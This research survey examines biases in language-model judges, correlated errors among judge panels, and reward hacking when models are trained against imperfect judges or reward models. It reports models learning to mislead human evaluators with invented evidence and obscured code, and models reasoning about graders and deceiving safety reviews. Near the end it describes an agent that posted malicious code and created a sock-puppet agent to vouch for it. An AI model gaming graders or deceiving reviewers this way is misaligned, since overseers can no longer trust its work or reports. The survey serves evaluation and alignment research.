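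*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four language models as judges, which had to choose the better summary in each pair. Swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. Choosing at random would change the verdict on about half the pairs, so the least consistent judge was no more consistent than chance. Some pairs may have been almost equal in quality, which would make consistency harder.

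Judges differ in which position they favour and how strongly. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders for 794 pairs and the first in both orders for one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports how far the first answer's share of wins lay from 50%. Among 21 judges, the distance ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 for the small Qwen 3 8B. But a judge that favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others can score close to zero on this measure even if its verdict often changes when the answers are swapped.

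Researchers commonly have a judge compare two answers in both orders and average the results. This stops either answer from benefiting from its position, but it doesn't recover the verdict an unbiased judge would have given. If a judge always picks the second answer, each answer wins once and the result is a tie, even if one is much better. *OSCAR* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which Llama 4 Scout appeared only 54% as sensitive to differences in quality after averaging as it did when the researchers modelled its order bias explicitly.

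*Judging the Judges* (2026) compares answers with padded and truncated versions to separate length from quality. Three of the four judges tended to prefer the padded version, while the fourth, Claude, slightly preferred the original. All four chose the complete answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time, so they weren't responding to length alone.

Some judges favour short answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), five reward models chose between a right and a wrong answer to school mathematics problems. Skywork-Qwen-8B chose correctly 85% of the time when the right answer was concise and 71% when it was wordy. Three others showed the same pattern. The fifth, DeBERTa, chose correctly 50% of the time when the right answer was concise and 84% when it was wordy. Correcting all five models for an assumed bias towards long answers would have made most of them worse.

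### Self-preference and similar models

A judge may approve its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one, rather than because it favors its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing the judge's verdicts on its own wrong answers with its verdicts on wrong answers to the same questions from another model of similar ability, and counting only the extra preference for its own answers as bias. *QEDBench* made a related adjustment for proof quality and found almost no preference for models from the judge's own family, at most 0.03 on its scale from 0 to 1.

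Judges may also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers to hard exam questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the small Qwen model. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. Leaving a judge's own model out of a ranking therefore doesn't make the ranking fair.

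### Language

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight judges the same requests and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The general-purpose models' average ratings differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Hindi and Hebrew got some of the highest ratings, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest. Reward models showed a similar pattern. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores.

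Models tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about a text, but this explained only part of the difference between languages.

Researchers usually validate judges by testing whether they pick the better of two answers in the same language. That test can't detect a bias towards one language, because raising both scores equally leaves the better answer ahead. The bias matters when a safety filter applies the same cut-off to every language. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of answers above the cut-off could differ between languages by up to 43 percentage points. In one case, a bad reply to the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so the filter would have blocked it in English and let it through in Ukrainian.

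A separate cut-off for each language would help, but the filter must first identify the language. When Zhou and colleagues put English text around Hindi requests, a standard tool labelled 44% of them as English. The filter then applied the English cut-off to those requests, and the share it accepted rose from 50% to 75%.

### Why a panel adds less than its size suggests

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes, but models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among them at random. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did more accurate models, even when different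 companies had built them.

Goel and colleagues also found, in a study of 130 models, that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Their measure, like Cohen's kappa, removes the agreement expected by chance. Differences in question difficulty didn't seem to explain much of the trend.

Suppose three judges are each wrong about 20% of outputs and decide by majority vote. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges are wrong or all three are:

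3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

Now suppose that half of each judge's errors are shared. One output in ten misleads all three judges, and each judge is independently wrong about 11.1% of the rest, so each is still wrong 20% of the time overall. The majority's error rate is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (3 × 0.111² × 0.889 + 0.111³) ≈ 0.131.

| | Unrelated errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One judge is wrong | 20% | 20% |
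| Majority of three is wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Majority of nine is wrong | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| Verdict is wrong when all three agree | 1.5% | 13.8% |

In the second column, adding judges can't bring the error rate below 10%. Unanimous verdicts are about nine times as likely to be wrong as they would be if the judges' errors were unrelated.

Real panels have been similarly disappointing. On Grayzel's 1,000 proofs, the majority vote of three cheap judges agreed with people 86.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the best single judge. A panel still gives some protection against choosing the wrong judge, because the judge that did best on the sample of 200 wasn't the best on the full set.

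A panel also makes it easy to adjust strictness. Requiring all three judges to approve, instead of two, lowered the false approval rate from about 16% to 7% and raised the false rejection rate from about 9% to 22%.

Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev, a model that returns only probabilities without written reasoning, with three ordinary language models from 2026. On the ratings where Jev was most confidently wrong, the other models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time; if their errors were unrelated, this would happen about 50% of the time. Human raters had disagreed on most of these cases, so some of Jev's "errors" may have been reasonable verdicts. Still, no panel of models the researchers tried was significantly more accurate than its best member.

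### Where model judges match people

Model judges are very accurate when they only have to compare a short answer with an answer key. Luong and colleagues' automatic grader made 9 mistakes on 800 answers to olympiad problems. It can match "all real numbers except −4" to an equivalent formula in the key, which a simple text comparison would miss.

Judges can also help choose between attempts at a proof. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used ProofGrader to pick the best one for each problem. Experts gave its picks an average of 4.1 points out of 7. Choosing by the experts' final scores would have given 4.6, the highest possible average. An expert working alone would probably fall short of that too, so ProofGrader may be closer to human performance than to that maximum. A version of o3 that could only call each proof correct or incorrect made picks that averaged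 2.5, partly because it couldn't rank the proofs within either group.

Comparisons between model judges and people on ordinary writing and conversation are mixed. Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often each human rater matched the average of the others, and how often model judges matched the average of all the raters. The best model judge beat the typical rater by 3 to 16 points on three of six datasets, was about level on one, and was behind by 8 and 12 points on the other two. The method slightly favours the models, because an average of more ratings is a steadier target and the best of several judges can be picked after seeing the results. The models' largest lead was on the Reddit questions, where knowing the author predicted the ratings about as well as any judge did.

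Trained models are less reliable on judgements that need expertise and have no answer key. For example, in Baig and colleagues' comparison of research proposals, most models did about as well as guessing.

### When the judge is weaker than the model it judges

A model judging without an answer key may use its own answer instead. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself and underrated those that were more accurate.

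Suppose a judge model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly and marks another model's answer correct only when it matches its own. A weaker model answers 50% correctly, all of them among the judge's 70%. A stronger model answers the judge's 70% correctly plus another 20%. When the judge and another model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The judge then gives the weaker model a score of 50% + 0.6 × 30% = 68% and the stronger model 70% + 0.6 × 10% = 76%. The real gap is 40 points, but the judge's scores differ by only 8, and it marks the stronger model wrong on every question that only the stronger model answered correctly.

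Real judges can do better than this because they also read the explanation and may recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found. A reference solution also helps, though unsolved problems don't have one. With a reference solution, Grayzel's best cheap judges performed about as well as far more expensive models. In another study he cites, cheap judges without one were about 10% less accurate than the leading models.

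## Training a model to satisfy an imperfect judge

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on outputs that nobody selected for their appeal to that judge. Training does select them. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 5% of wrong answers, and a model makes 20 independent wrong attempts at a question and keeps any that passes. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The judge is no worse than before, but on 64% of such questions the model ends up with an approved wrong answer.

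The overall damage depends on how many questions the model can't answer. Suppose a judge approves every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, the model has a 50% chance of answering 50 correctly on each attempt, and it always gets the other 50 wrong. If the model tries each question once, the judge approves about 29 answers, of which 13% are wrong. If the model can try each question up to 20 times, stopping once an answer is approved, the judge approves about 82 answers, of which 42% are wrong. Most of the additional approved answers are to questions the model can't answer.

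Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem in real programs. They had models write many solutions to programming exercises, then ran the solutions that passed each exercise's own short list of tests against a much longer list. Weaker models' passing programs failed the longer list more often, so for some of these models no number of retries could match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers added a point for each correct program and subtracted points for each wrong one that had passed the short list, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. If a wrong program lost more points than a correct one earned, the best number could be zero. Proof checkers are an exception, because they don't accept invalid proofs and a retry only takes time.

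Unlike retrying, training changes the model itself, so it can shift the model's wrong answers towards the kinds that the judge approves.

### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues treat correctness, human approval and predicted human approval as separate rewards. Training maximises only predicted approval, which is a trained proxy for what people would approve.

An example with invented figures shows how training a model against a proxy for human judgment can amplify people's errors. Suppose that hurried readers approve 60% of the wrong answers that quote a passage, because they have no time to look the quotation up, and 30% of the wrong answers that don't. At first, 20% of the model's wrong answers contain a quotation, so readers approve 36% of its wrong answers. The model is then trained against a reward model that has learned from their verdicts, and the share of its wrong answers with a quotation,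 real or invented, rises to 90%. The same readers now approve 57% of its wrong answers, though they judge as they did before. A developer who looked only at approval would think that the model had improved.

Some flawed outputs score well on the proxy but are easy for people to reject. Wen and colleagues mention a model that produced barely readable text after researchers trained it to write summaries sharing as many words as possible with a reference summary. Fooling people is harder because the model never observes human approval during training. It can only learn tricks that work on the proxy, and some of those will also work on people.

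### More approval, no more correctness

To test whether this happens in practice, Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 to answer questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder to solve programming problems. They trained Llama 2 in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on answers to this kind of question, and the other on about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena.

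For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people checked a program mostly by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, 34 on average. The two-test check matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

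Then 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False approval rate, before → after |
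|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly rose in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which problems the model failed. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

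The judges tried at least as hard after the model's training as before it. They used the full three minutes on questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Depending on the task, 71% to 90% of the judges made more mistakes after the training, so a few gullible people did not cause the result.

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Before training, it sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more convincing and its faulty reasoning was harder to spot.

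The programs had become harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled logic. They also contained fewer of the common mistakes that the students looked for first. Some wrong programs passed every test that a student wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. On one problem, such a program passed only 27% of the official tests. A program by the model's earlier version had passed 58%, but its tidy layout made the mistake easy to find.

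As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the problems. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate rose much less than it had with the proxy rewards. On the passage questions, judges often said they were unsure, because the training had not rewarded the model for explaining itself well. These results suggest that the flawed rewards, rather than training in general, made the judges' task harder.

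### A dispute over the set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the experiment's code cut the passages given to the question-answering model from about 5,000 tokens on average to fewer than 500. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the question-answering model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

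They then trained a newer model, Llama 3.1, against the Chatbot Arena reward model and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after training in the original set-up. When they hid the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen's group replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They wrote that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article. The second point is only partly convincing, because the people in the experiment had the passage and could check some of it in three minutes, whereas the reward model could check none of it.

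The critique doesn't overturn the human results, because Chandna and colleagues never showed their model's answers to people. A model that is right 72% of the time still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers are. Chandna and colleagues also define *reward hacking* as a rise in the proxy's score while accuracy falls. That definition excludes a model whose score rises while its accuracy stays flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

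The programming result looks more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The experiment used only ten judges and a small, now very old model. Its proxy, two simple tests, left almost everything about a program unchecked.

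Both sides agree that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but they disagree about how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Their contrasting results suggest that it depends heavily on the information available to the reward model. Training can reward correct answers if the reward model has the passage to check them against, but otherwise it rewards only how correct they sound.

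### Tests that make the same mistake every time

Wen and colleagues' experiment used very short lists of tests, as do the widely used MBPP coding exercises, which have about three tests each. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined how having so few tests affects training. Zhang rewarded one version of a small coding model for passing the original tests and another for passing about a hundred extra tests per exercise, keeping the rest of the training identical. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance and repeated the experiment with two other small models.

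Many incorrect programs passed the short list, and the same ones passed every time. According to Zhang, earlier work found that random error rates of up to 15% do models little harm, but that deliberately planted systematic errors could make training stall or collapse.

In Zhang's experiment, the errors did no measurable harm. The short list inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but the two versions scored only 0.2 points apart on new exercises. The model also didn't learn to exploit the gaps. It had written the same kinds of wrong programs before training, and they became no more common. Some of the apparent errors weren't real. Zhang audited all 2,821 approvals that the extra tests contradicted and confirmed a bug in about 48% of them.

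These models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps on simple exercises. Wen and colleagues used larger models and much harder problems, and a model that can't solve a problem has more to gain from a program that merely passes. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

### How far to optimise

Before either experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a developer optimises harder against a reward model. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so the study used a large reward model in place of human judges. The large model's scores counted as the truth, and smaller reward models were trained to predict its choices.

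The researchers optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the program draws *n* answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In both cases, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the outputs had moved from the original model's. It is 0 if every output is as likely as before, and it grows as outputs that used to be rare become common. For best-of-n it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

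Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. The change in the true score was then close to

*d*(*a* − *bd*) for best-of-n, and

*d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where *a* and *b* are constants that differ between the two methods and can depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is back at its starting point when *d* = *a*/*b*. With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the "best" of 24 million would give an answer no better on average than the first one drawn.

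The score rises at first because answers that the reward model likes tend to be better. Random noise in its predictions wastes part of this gain but can't reverse it. If the true scores and the noise both follow bell curves, the real share of the predicted gain is

variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise),

so noise with half the variance of the true scores wastes a third of the gain, however hard anyone optimises.

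Gao and colleagues instead attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Reward models held up better when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they learned almost nothing.

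These curves show only how the trained proxy compares with the source of the verdicts, which Gao and colleagues treat as infallible. They acknowledge that they left out cases where people approve something that only appears to be what they want, which Wen and colleagues went on to study. They also warn that the curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

Some methods train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used in place of the truth. Correcting for length didn't eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

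Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*).

A developer should therefore stop when *K* is about log *M*, because going further adds nothing and risks a loss. The formula also implies that more data helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in Aouad and colleagues' experiments, raises √log *M* by only about 40%. The rule fitted their results well, even when random noise reversed a third of the comparisons. But a model's score again stood in for the truth, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

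### Models that think about their graders

In the experiments so far, models could find a judge's weaknesses through trial and error. Recent models also reason explicitly about the judge. In Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of the safety organisation Apollo Research discusses transcripts in which models think about how a grader will score them, and others in which they deceive safety reviews. These individual transcripts are evidence that such behaviour occurs, but they don't measure how often.

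Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, warned publicly in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued that training rewards models for scoring highly rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

Christiano's example came from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in its way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. This is a more active deception than a persuasive wrong answer. But we can't tell from this example alone whether the model learned to do this from rewards based on human approval.

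In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says he expects better graders and fixes for known exploits to help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh human verdicts as the model changes and train a new reward model on them. If a developer covers the same distance *d* in *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of *bd* log *k*. They didn't test this prediction, and it assumes *a* and *b* stay the same in every round.

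Collecting new human verdicts corrects a reward model's mistake only if people recognize the wrong answer and reject it, so that the next reward model can learn from the rejection. In Wen and colleagues' study, after the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, human judges approved 65% of its wrong answers on the questions used to compare false approvals. A new reward model trained on those verdicts would have learned the same mistake more thoroughly.

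Developers can avoid human error by using rewards that a program can check, but the program may check too little. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model trained on multiple-choice questions, many with guessable answers, so the model could earn its reward by picking the right option for bad reasons. In *ContextRL* (2026), people examined responses that the researchers suspected had earned undeserved rewards, and confirmed faulty reasoning or invented details in 95.8% of them. Judges given more reference material caught more of these responses.

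Another approach is to correct the reward for the judge's known error rates, much as the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects a count. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer, where a model judges from a screenshot whether the agent has finished its task. According to the paper, false approvals are especially harmful because they reinforce failed attempts, while false rejections mainly slow learning. But training can change the error rates that the correction relies on, as in the example with quotations, where the false approval rate rose from 36% to 57%.

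When a judge scores answers against a rubric, testing its accuracy on ordinary answers may not show whether a model can exploit it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested its judge on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 deliberately bad ones, including some that were wrong but plausible and some that tried to manipulate the judge. Removing a rule-based check left the judge's accuracy on ordinary responses about the same, at 95.3%, but raised the share of responses with no final answer that it approved to 15.1%. The differences were modest, but a model can earn the same undeserved reward repeatedly during training. Zhang cites another 2026 study in which models exploited rubrics more as training went on.

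Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of training with several judges. Suppose three judges each wrongly approve 5% of wrong answers, and an answer must satisfy all three. If their errors are unrelated, a model that makes 20 wrong attempts gets at least one approved about 0.25% of the time. If half of each judge's errors are shared, that rises to about 40%, compared with 64% for a single judge. Training makes this worse because it favours the answers that fool every judge. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that groups of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".
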